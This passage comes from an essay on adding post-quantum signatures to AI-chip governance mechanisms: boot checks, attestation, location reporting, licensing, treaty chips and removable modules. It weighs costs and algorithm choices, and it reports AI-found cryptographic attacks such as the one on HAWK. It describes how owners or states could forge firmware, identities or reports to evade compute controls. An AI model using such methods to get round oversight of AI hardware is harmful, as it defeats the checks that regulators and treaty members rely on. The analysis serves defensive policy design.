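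A manufacturer could reuse a one-time key by restoring its signing machine from a backup that still listed used keys as available. NIST's rules for LMS therefore require signers to keep the keys in hardware that won't export them, which also makes it hard to recover if a machine breaks. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by dividing the keys among several machines in advance. Each signature includes the number of the one-time key that made it, so both auditors and forgers can look for repeats in published releases.

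Running out of keys is easier to avoid. A manufacturer that signed three releases a week for nine years would need about 1,400 keys, which is more than the smallest standard tree provides but far fewer than the million in the table.

### Signing reports

Attestation is harder because the chip has to sign with its own secret key, often many times a day, in a building that a suspect may control. Hash-based signatures are a poor fit. With LMS, the chip would have to keep a record of which one-time keys it had used, and an owner who could restore an earlier copy of its memory could make it reuse one. SLH-DSA needs no such record, but one signature in the version above takes about 2.5 million hashes, or a third of a second on the simple circuit.

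ML-DSA is faster, and its keys and signatures are a manageable size. Suppose each report carries one signature and two certificates, each with its own public key and signature. Together these would take up 480 bytes with ECDSA P-384 and about 19,000 with ML-DSA-87. If 150,000 chips reported hourly, they would send 2.9 gigabytes of this data an hour, which is trivial for a data centre. Reporting every second would raise that to 10 terabytes an hour, so designers would probably have the verifier store the certificates so that chips didn't have to resend them with every report.

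Signing time causes more trouble for location checks, because the landmark server counts any delay as distance. ML-DSA makes a candidate signature, discards it if it would reveal something about the secret key, and tries again. The strongest version needs about four attempts on average, but sometimes many more. If signing in firmware took 20 milliseconds, the check could only place the chip within 3,000 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur instead of 1,000, and the larger area includes southern China. A fast accelerator would avoid most of this delay. The chip could also answer immediately with a short code made from the session key and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

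New implementations can have side channels of their own, and Zhu and Liu stress that quantum-resistant mathematics does not protect against them. A common defence, masking, splits each secret into random parts so that measuring one reveals nothing, but it can multiply the time and circuit area that signing takes. FN-DSA, another lattice signature that NIST has chosen, looks attractive for frequent reports because its signatures are much shorter, but it relies on complex random sampling that Zhu and Liu say is difficult to build in hardware.

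Boot code doesn't need masking, because it has no secret to protect, though it does need protection against induced faults that skip the check.

### Engineers, review and delay

The figures here are illustrative because manufacturers do not publish such costs. Suppose ten engineers spend a year on post-quantum boot code, attestation and testing, at $500,000 each including overheads, and outside review costs another $1 million. If the manufacturer sells a million chips, the $6 million total is $6 per chip, or 0.02 per cent of a $30,000 price.

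Delay would cost much more. A million chips sold over two years at that price bring in $1.25 billion a month. If adding post-quantum signatures delayed the launch by one month and competitors took the sales, the lost revenue would be about 200 times the engineering bill. A team can probably avoid this if it starts early, but may not if it receives a new legal requirement shortly before the design freeze. A regulator can therefore reduce the cost considerably by announcing the requirement a full design cycle ahead.

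Quantum resistance is worth its cost C if C < p × L, where p is the chance of a break and L is the expected damage a break would add. With a 37 per cent chance of a break within nine years, spending $6 million is justified if L exceeds about $16 million, roughly the price of 540 chips. A month's delay would raise that threshold to about $3.4 billion. Preventing a state from secretly training a forbidden model might be worth that much, but preventing a few smugglers from evading location checks would not.

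Saving money on review would be a mistake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by mistakes in how programmers had implemented sound algorithms. Developers can correct a library, but a similar mistake in boot code would stay in every chip made from that design. Post-quantum code has also been in use for fewer years, so people have had less time to find its faults. Certification adds more work because a laboratory has to test the finished module, and the process often takes more than a year.

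If the security team has thirty people, the ten engineers in this example are a third of its capacity for a year, and they might otherwise have built fault detectors or memory encryption. Licensing a tested security block, or reusing one from another product, might reduce the number needed to two or three. The fifth premise, that prevention costs less than the expected loss, is therefore much easier to satisfy for a company that can use an existing design.

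### What manufacturers would do anyway

From 1 January 2027, a US purchasing rule requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security systems. The rule covers AI chips only when agencies buy them for those systems, but manufacturers prefer to sell the same chips to everyone. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA addressed its December advisory to vendors as well as to the owners and operators of national security systems.

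The rule will soon show how far chipmakers have got with adding post-quantum checks. If a chip takes two years to go from design freeze to sale, the designers of a chip launched in January 2027 settled its boot code in early 2025. Unless they included a post-quantum check, agencies that want the chip will need an exception.

Civilian agencies have more time, with deadlines for signatures running from 2031 to 2035. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, reports that a June memo from the White House budget office takes into account the availability of commercial products for the systems due last. A slow supplier could therefore delay the whole programme.

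Some manufacturers have already started adding quantum resistance. Intel's *Securing the Future* claims that the company introduced quantum-resistant authentication of microcode in 2023 and now includes it in laptop and server processors. Intel promises that all its new platforms will comply fully with post-quantum standards by 2030. These are the company's own claims, and checking microcode is only part of readiness level 2. Compliance in 2030 would also come too late for a chip whose design freezes in 2027 and that goes on sale in 2029.

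Any chipmaker can also use open-source designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. Its first version could check LMS signatures on firmware, and the second added an accelerator for ML-DSA. OpenTitan, a Google-backed project, has a security chip that can check SLH-DSA signatures as it boots. AI chipmakers can build on these designs, and outsiders have already had a chance to examine the code. But the existence of a published design does not prove that a particular AI chip contains it, or that the manufacturer has switched on the post-quantum check.

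Pressure from large customers is harder to judge. The eight companies that backed the government's call in December include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which buy enormous numbers of AI chips, and some of them design their own. Their two-sentence text in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* promises help with the transition "across the internet" but does not mention hardware.

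Companies have adopted post-quantum encryption much faster than post-quantum signatures. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* reports that most of the traffic the company handles already uses ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, finds ML-DSA much less common because companies worry more about the decryption of stored messages than about forgery. Some companies have begun to sign software and certificates with ML-DSA. Without a governance requirement, chips will probably get post-quantum firmware checks first and post-quantum device identities later. Chip governance needs both, and a requirement would make the most difference for attestation.

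Requiring a feature that a manufacturer already planned to include adds almost no cost or protection, but a regulator still needs to check that the feature works. It could ask the manufacturer to prepare test firmware with a valid RSA signature and a faulty post-quantum one, then load it on a few chips taken from ordinary stock. A chip that runs the firmware is not quantum-ready, even if the manufacturer says it is. The regulator should also check which algorithm signs the chip's reports and whether the factory recorded a post-quantum identity key. A small team could run these checks on every leading AI chip.

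### Anthropic's lattice results

The choice of algorithm became harder on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack appeared in one of four papers on lattice cryptography, all based on results that unreleased versions of Claude had found. Its speed advantage over earlier attacks becomes large as the lattices grow.

Both standards use structured lattices. Describing a general lattice takes a large table of numbers. In a structured one, a single row of the table determines many others, so keys are smaller and calculations faster. Ryan explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattice as a general one. Anthropic's algorithm instead exploits the structure.

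The size of each structured block is called its degree, n. The work required grows exponentially with n in the known attacks, but in the new one it grows roughly as n^(log n), with a multiplier in the exponent that depends on how many blocks the scheme uses. This is called quasi-polynomial growth. The table illustrates the difference using invented constants, with the older attack taking 2^(n/2) steps and the new one taking 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

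| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

With these constants, the new attack is far worse than the old one at the small size and becomes better somewhere above degree 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have a degree of 256. Their stronger versions keep that degree and use more blocks, so they never approach the degrees at which the new attack is better.

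The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks on the standards, and those are already far from feasible. The panel estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that run on ordinary computers.

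The panel thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but does not know whether any of them will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate work that uses a recent OpenAI result to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the other three papers raised the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. That is little help for signatures at present, since ML-DSA and FN-DSA both use structured lattices.

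CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which a scheme can be replaced quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of algorithms, including less efficient ones. Ryan advises people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now and watch for guidance, which he expects to take weeks or months. His advice is sensible for software, but a designer who has to freeze boot code in January 2027 cannot wait for that guidance and needs a choice that will remain sound whatever the guidance turns out to be.

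Some alarming claims about lattices turn out to be wrong. Earlier in 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Simon claimed a quantum algorithm that would solve lattice problems in polynomial time, which would have been far more serious than Anthropic's result. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by mid-August three researchers, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, had shown that the algorithm could not work, so no correction to Simon's proof could save it. A manufacturer that had abandoned lattices when the claim appeared would have discarded good work.

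### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a better example of what can go wrong with a new signature scheme. In May 2026 it was the only lattice-based algorithm among the nine in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on it that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice.

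HAWK hides a simple lattice by transforming it, and a forger has to recover the transformation. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would reduce recovering the transformation to a problem of about half the size, but they did not have a suitable symmetry, which Claude later found. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) gives the effect on each version of HAWK.

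| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic's program could recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a 96-core server. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

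HAWK was unusually risky. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team had pushed for maximum efficiency and "went one step too far" compared with the standardised methods. Three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded. A human researcher reached similar results later that week, so AI may have brought this discovery forward by only a few days. The attack doesn't apply to ML-DSA.

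For a chipmaker, the most useful lesson is the value of a large security margin. A chip with HAWK-1024 in its boot code would have lost 106 bits of security overnight, but still nobody could have forged a signature. A HAWK-512 chip would have been left with a margin close to that of 2,048-bit RSA against ordinary computers, and its designer would have had good reason to fear a further improvement in the attack.

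Anthropic spent about the same amount on AES, the standard symmetric cipher, and gained much less. Claude made an attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and does not threaten the full cipher. In preliminary work on SHA-1 and Poseidon, two hash functions that LMS and SLH-DSA do not use, the gains were less than tenfold. AES has had 25 years of scrutiny and HAWK only a few, so these results don't show that one type of mathematics is more secure than another. They do support choosing the older and simpler option for anything that nobody can change.

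### Choosing where each signature goes

The main options can be combined, and each has a different weakness.

| Response | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LMS in fixed boot code | 1,772-byte signatures and strict records at the signer | Using a one-time key twice allows forgery |
| SLH-DSA in fixed boot code | 29,792-byte signatures | The NSA's approved list has left it out |
| Hybrid of LMS and ML-DSA-87 | 6,399 bytes of signatures and two checks to review | Losing either key stops all updates |
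| Strongest version of ML-DSA | 2,207 more bytes per signature than the weakest | Little help if structured lattices fail generally |
| Replaceable ML-DSA in firmware | Spare memory and a later upgrade | Depends on secure boot code and a cooperative owner |

A hash-based signature suits boot code because it adds no new mathematical assumption. The chip already relies on a hash function to measure its software. If that function failed, a forger could replace a genuine release with malicious firmware that has the same hash, whatever algorithm had signed the release. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA. It does not affect LMS either. The choice between them depends mostly on the signer. A manufacturer with a guarded signing machine and careful staff can use LMS, which also meets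 the NSA's requirements. SLH-DSA is safer for an organisation that might lose track of its keys.

The protection a hybrid gives depends on which algorithms it combines. RSA with ML-DSA protects against a sudden classical attack on lattices, but once a quantum computer can break RSA, ML-DSA is the only protection left. With LMS and ML-DSA, an attacker would still have to break both, and ML-DSA would prevent forgery if the signer reused an LMS key. But each additional check adds code that nobody can correct, and a programming error in one check could let an attacker bypass both. A hybrid is probably worth that risk for a treaty mechanism that rival states have to trust, but a location check for exported chips could rely on LMS alone.

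Suppose RSA has a 37 per cent chance of failing during the nine years, ML-DSA 10 per cent and LMS 1 per cent, including mistakes by the signer. The RSA figure is the central estimate, and the other two are guesses. If the failures are independent, each option gives the following chance that someone can forge firmware:

| Signature that the boot code requires | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|
| RSA alone | 37% |
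| ML-DSA alone | 10% |
| RSA and ML-DSA | 3.7% |
| LMS alone | 1% |
| LMS and ML-DSA | 0.1% |

The failures may well be correlated, since the same AI system could attack several schemes in the same month. In the worst case, RSA would always have failed by the time ML-DSA did, so a hybrid of the two would be no better than ML-DSA alone. But replacing RSA with ML-DSA would still be worthwhile unless ML-DSA were at least as likely to fail. The fear of choosing the wrong algorithm is therefore a weak reason to keep the old one, and weaker still when LMS is available for the part that cannot be changed.

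LMS and SLH-DSA don't suit frequent signing by the chip, so device identity and attestation need a different algorithm. ML-DSA-87 in firmware is the best available choice. If someone later finds a serious weakness in structured lattices, on which ML-DSA relies, a chip whose boot code verifies updates with LMS can still accept a genuine update to another algorithm. But the factory's record of the chip's ML-DSA identity key could not then be used to register the new key, so a cautious manufacturer could also record an SLH-DSA public key derived from the same permanent secret. That key is only 64 bytes long, and the chip would need to sign with it perhaps once in its life, so a third of a second per signature would not matter.

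## The argument applied to four designs

Post-quantum readiness should be a design priority for a chip meant to verify a long-term treaty. For a licensed accelerator designed in 2027, the post-quantum boot check should be a priority, and other post-quantum features can wait. Location reporting on chips already sold justifies only a firmware and server upgrade, and a removable module mostly needs a dependable replacement plan. The table gives the starting position for each design and the chance of a break, assuming the central rate of 5 per cent a year.

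| Design | Main attacker | Governance window | Chance of a break | Fixed at manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting by firmware | Smuggler | Until the chips retire, around the end of 2031 | 23% | Boot code, key fuses and any permanent secret |
| Built-in licensing | Company or state that owns a large cluster | Until the end of 2035 | 37% | Boot code, fault detectors and any licence circuits |
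| FlexHEG for a treaty | State secretly breaking the rules | 25 years, over several generations of chips | 72% | Boot code and signature circuits in each generation |
| Removable module | Data-centre owner | About four years per module | 19% | The module's boot code and the AI chip's own |

### Location reporting on chips already sold

Location reports would let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. O'Gara and colleagues think this could reduce the pressure to extend export controls to more countries. Firmware is the quickest way to add location reporting to chips already in use. Several components on an accelerator have their own firmware and come from different makers, so a regulator would not always need the main chip designer's help, as Petrie and Aarne point out. But location reporting added this way is only as secure as the hardware it runs on, and the old boot code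 still controls which firmware runs.

The manufacturer can add a post-quantum signature to each location reply, and the regulator can update its landmark servers to check it. The manufacturer can also register a new identity key for each chip before the break. Location checks would then stay sound even after someone forges firmware, but only on chips whose firmware cannot read the secret behind the key.

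Beyond that, the only options are outside the chip, such as site visits and seals on servers. A regulator could at least start with sites whose chips have boot checks weaker than 3,072-bit RSA or the P-384 elliptic curve. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures*, a page that promotes a vendor's signing products, reports that the NSA pointed operators to these two options for classical roots of trust.

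This is enough because the window is short and smugglers are unlikely to have access to a quantum computer by 2031. Heffernan compares IonQ's estimate of 19,397 qubits for an attack on elliptic curves with the 98 and 120 qubits of two machines now in service. The 23 per cent in the table therefore probably overstates the quantum danger to these chips, and much of the remaining risk comes from possible mathematical attacks. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip without forging anything.

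The argument supports readiness level 1 here, using software alone. Effort should go first to investigating chips that stop replying. If faults or maintenance kept 1 per cent of 100,000 tracked chips from replying in a given week, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads and could easily overlook a smuggler's chips. Better maintenance records and quick follow-up visits would help inspectors catch more smuggling than a new signature algorithm would.

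This would change if the undisclosed discoveries by AI companies included an attack on these chips' signatures that needed little computing power and ran on ordinary computers. Smugglers could then buy forged firmware or forge replies themselves, so registering new identity keys would become the most urgent job.

### Licensing in an accelerator designed in 2027

The owner of a licensed cluster has a stronger motive to forge than a smuggler does, because even disconnected chips slow down or stop without a valid licence.

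A design finalised in 2027 will probably check licences in firmware. The cheapest approach that Ansari describes adapts the counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, memory use and network traffic, and adds a maximum set by the licence. He considers it the weakest design against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. More secure metering still needs years of research. If the check runs in firmware, the boot code has to reject any firmware that skips it.

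Licences also make later upgrades easier to enforce. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops working. The owner can load licences through any channel, including a one-way link into an isolated data centre. A manufacturer could therefore postpone the move to post-quantum licence signatures until a later update, as long as the boot code already checks a post-quantum signature.

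An elliptic-curve boot check on a chip sold at the end of 2030 would rely on a deprecated algorithm for the chip's whole working life. According to *Zirah* (2026), a paper on an experimental signing device, NIST's final transition report deprecates the elliptic-curve signature ECDSA after 2030 and disallows it after 2035. These rules do not bind private data centres, but they would make the chip harder to sell to governments.

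It is harder to decide whether the same engineers should work on tamper resistance instead, and the answer depends on how often other attacks work. At the central rate, about 24 per cent of the chips' working time would come after a break. If other attacks work half the time, a post-quantum boot check protects 12 per cent of the working time. To protect as much through tamper resistance, the engineers would have to reduce the success rate of those other attacks from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent, which is a lot to expect from a small team. But if other attacks work 90 per cent of the time, reducing that to 86 per cent would protect more working time than the boot check, and a few well-placed fault detectors might achieve it.

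Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre chips would take 2 to 10 person-years. The ten engineers in the earlier cost example could do that work in a year. But a manufacturer that reuses an existing security block may need only two or three engineers for the boot check, and technicians can add seals and cameras after the sale. The boot check therefore competes for engineers mainly with other features that have to be in the silicon.

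Some of those features protect the boot check, because an induced fault can bypass it whatever algorithm it uses. Designers should therefore protect the boot code against such faults first, then add the post-quantum check and, if they run short of time, leave the enclosure until after the design freeze.

The argument supports level 2, with a factory record of a post-quantum identity key so that the manufacturer can upgrade usage reports later. These measures would not be enough for the design with thousands of licence-checking blocks, because secure boot code could not repair their fixed elliptic-curve circuits. Anyone who chose that design would also have to settle the licence algorithm at the freeze.

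Tamper resistance should take priority if the chip has a physical weakness that is cheap to exploit and that nobody could fix after sale. One example would be a weakness that allowed an attack like TEE.fail on the AI chip's own memory. The owner could then defeat the licence from the day the chip arrived, and the boot check would protect very little.

### A flexHEG chip for a long treaty

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe for enforcing shared rules, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must approve and sign each update. The factory loads their public keys into each Guarantee Processor. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip locks if the owner hasn't installed a new one by then. If the group cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

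Suppose that in 2034 one member secretly learns to forge the others' signatures. It can write an update that removes the training limits from its own chips and sign it for every member, so the others' vetoes no longer protect them. Aarne and Petrie worry about a similar one-sided failure, in which a state finds a flaw that affects a large number of chips and then withholds its signature to block the repair. They think even the possibility of this could make the agreement unacceptable to major states.

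The victims might also struggle to prove what happened. Suppose inspectors find an update with a valid signature from a state that denies approving it. Petrie and Aarne note that proving the state did not sign would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. Even then, the forger could claim that the state had kept another copy of the key, and other members would have to decide whether the signature was forged or the state was lying.

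Suspicion can start long before anyone can forge a signature, because neither side can see the other's secret research. US agencies have already said, without naming the systems, that AI companies found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on whether advanced AI could break encryption. A rival government has even less chance of finding out, so it would have to assume that the United States might know of an attack. American negotiators would have similar doubts about their rival.

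A simple model from Aarne and Petrie helps to show why this matters. Two states can keep an agreement, or one can break it first to gain an advantage in an AI race. Suppose winning is worth one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning. They find that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe in the race could be enough to keep both states in the agreement. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, the threshold is

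1 − 1/(1.5 × 0.75),

or about 11 per cent. If secret forgery raised the first defector's chance of winning to 95 per cent, the threshold would rise to 30 per cent. The 95 per cent is only an illustration, but a state that trained forbidden models for a year before anyone noticed could build up a large lead. Many governments that would stay in the agreement at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe would then have a reason to leave.

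Some agreements would only require chips to report on their use, without enforcing any rules. Aarne and Petrie expect these agreements to be more stable, because other members can abandon the limits as soon as they detect a violation. Forged reports would prevent detection and so remove much of that advantage. The chips' identities therefore need as much protection as their firmware.

FlexHEG's method for counting operations relies on those identities. Each chip passes on a log of the operations that contributed to its data, so someone who had worked out a registered chip's secret key could connect unregistered chips under its identity and claim that their results had taken no computation to produce. Aarne and Petrie suggest that when a state says it has lost chips, refusing to license them could restore confidence, but a state that could forge licences could keep using the chips.

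Any agreement meant to last for decades should therefore require Level 3, but it need not do so at the start. Members could begin with existing chips and frequent inspections, provided they agreed on a date after which every new chip had to be fully post-quantum. At the central rate, the chance of a break during a three-year interim period is 14 per cent, which might be tolerable if the alternative is no agreement.

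Post-quantum algorithms would not remove all suspicion, since each side might fear that the other had secretly broken the replacement. One solution is for two blocs to each choose an algorithm and for the chip to require valid signatures from both. A bloc that trusted its own choice would not have to trust its rival's. This resembles Aarne and Petrie's proposal for duplicate security processors. It has a similar drawback, because designers would have more code to review and more ways to lock everyone out by mistake.

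For a treaty chip, quantum resistance should be a requirement from the first permanent design, especially in any irrevocable fallback version that guarantees owners a minimum level of computing. Petrie and Aarne warn that the parties could not repair a flaw in such a version without the owners' cooperation. Existing plans are less demanding. Petrie and Aarne mention that AI might speed up quantum computing, but they treat quantum resistance as an ideal and don't choose an algorithm. Their list of threats includes stolen authorisation keys but not forged signatures.

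Even so, the first effort should go to joint design and oversight of production, since a hidden weakness in the Guarantee Processor would defeat any signature scheme. Choosing post-quantum hardware during that design work would be a modest addition, because Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for an open processor design and their list of features already includes public-key hardware. The designers would need to keep frequent reports fast. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a study of industrial controllers, cites earlier tests in which hash-based signing took 88 to 99 per cent of each attestation exchange, so lattice-based signatures or occasional signed checkpoints would be more practical.

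Trust would no longer require full readiness if inspectors could read the firmware directly from running chips, without notice and without relying on the firmware to report its own contents. They could compare its hash with that of the approved release and catch a forged update even if its signature appeared valid. But members would have to allow inspectors into their most sensitive data centres, and flexHEG is supposed to make such access unnecessary.

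### A removable module outside the chip

A module that plugs into the server could monitor the AI chips and sign reports about them. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, already has management controllers that operators can replace without changing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne see these as a relatively simple place to add governance functions. A network card is another option, and cloud companies already fit their own, as Amazon does in its NVL72 systems.

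Replacing the management modules could be cheap. An NVL72 tray holds four AI chips, so a cluster of 150,000 chips would need 37,500 modules, one per tray. At an assumed $600 each, including labour, replacing them would cost $22.5 million, or 0.5 per cent of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. If each replacement took fifteen minutes, 20 technicians working eight hours a day would finish in about two months. Replacing the network cards would cost more because there is one for each chip. At $1,500 each, they would cost $225 million, or 5 per cent of the price of the chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that this is about the most extra cost developers would accept to satisfy a regulation. But operators may want new cards anyway as their networks get faster.

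Because the module is cheap to replace, the fourth premise fails for the module itself, provided the regulator can replace it before the break. The factory should register each new module's identity directly with the verifier, so that the registration doesn't depend on a signature from the old module. The verifier can then reject anything the old module signs. Petrie and Aarne do not set out a procedure for this handover, and a regulator would need to test one before relying on it.

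Replacing the module does not secure the AI chip behind it. If the chip still proves its identity with classical cryptography, an owner could forge that identity on a small computer, connect the computer to the module and use the real chip elsewhere. Or the owner could leave the chip in place and load forged firmware that gives the module false readings. The module would then sign a false report with a valid post-quantum signature.

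How much protection remains depends on where the module sits. A network card that carries all of a server's traffic can still control which other machines the server communicates with, even if the chip's firmware is forged, so it could limit the size of a cluster. Counting operations is harder because the card would have to read the chip's memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings. A management controller offers less protection because it is not on the main data path. It could still measure the server's power use, but that would reveal little about the purpose of the work.

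A cheap module may also protect its post-quantum key poorly. *Zirah* reports that the inexpensive chips that usually guard signing keys do not yet support post-quantum algorithms. A device built around one can keep its classical key inside the protected chip, but has to store and use the post-quantum key in an ordinary microcontroller. This could leave a regulator worse off, since the owner might steal the post-quantum key with simple tools years before anyone could break the classical one. Buyers should ask where the post-quantum key is stored as well as which algorithm it uses.

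Level 1 is enough for a module with a guaranteed replacement date. Designers should accept level 3 if an existing security block provides it and properly protects the key, but they should first make the module hard to separate from the chip. The best arrangement puts the module on the only data path and encloses both the module and the chip, although this slows each replacement.

All of this assumes the regulator can make owners replace their modules. If it cannot, because the modules have gone to hundreds of foreign customers or the owner is a state that refuses inspectors, the module's boot code is in practice as permanent as the chip's. The module should then have a post-quantum boot check and a post-quantum identity from the start.
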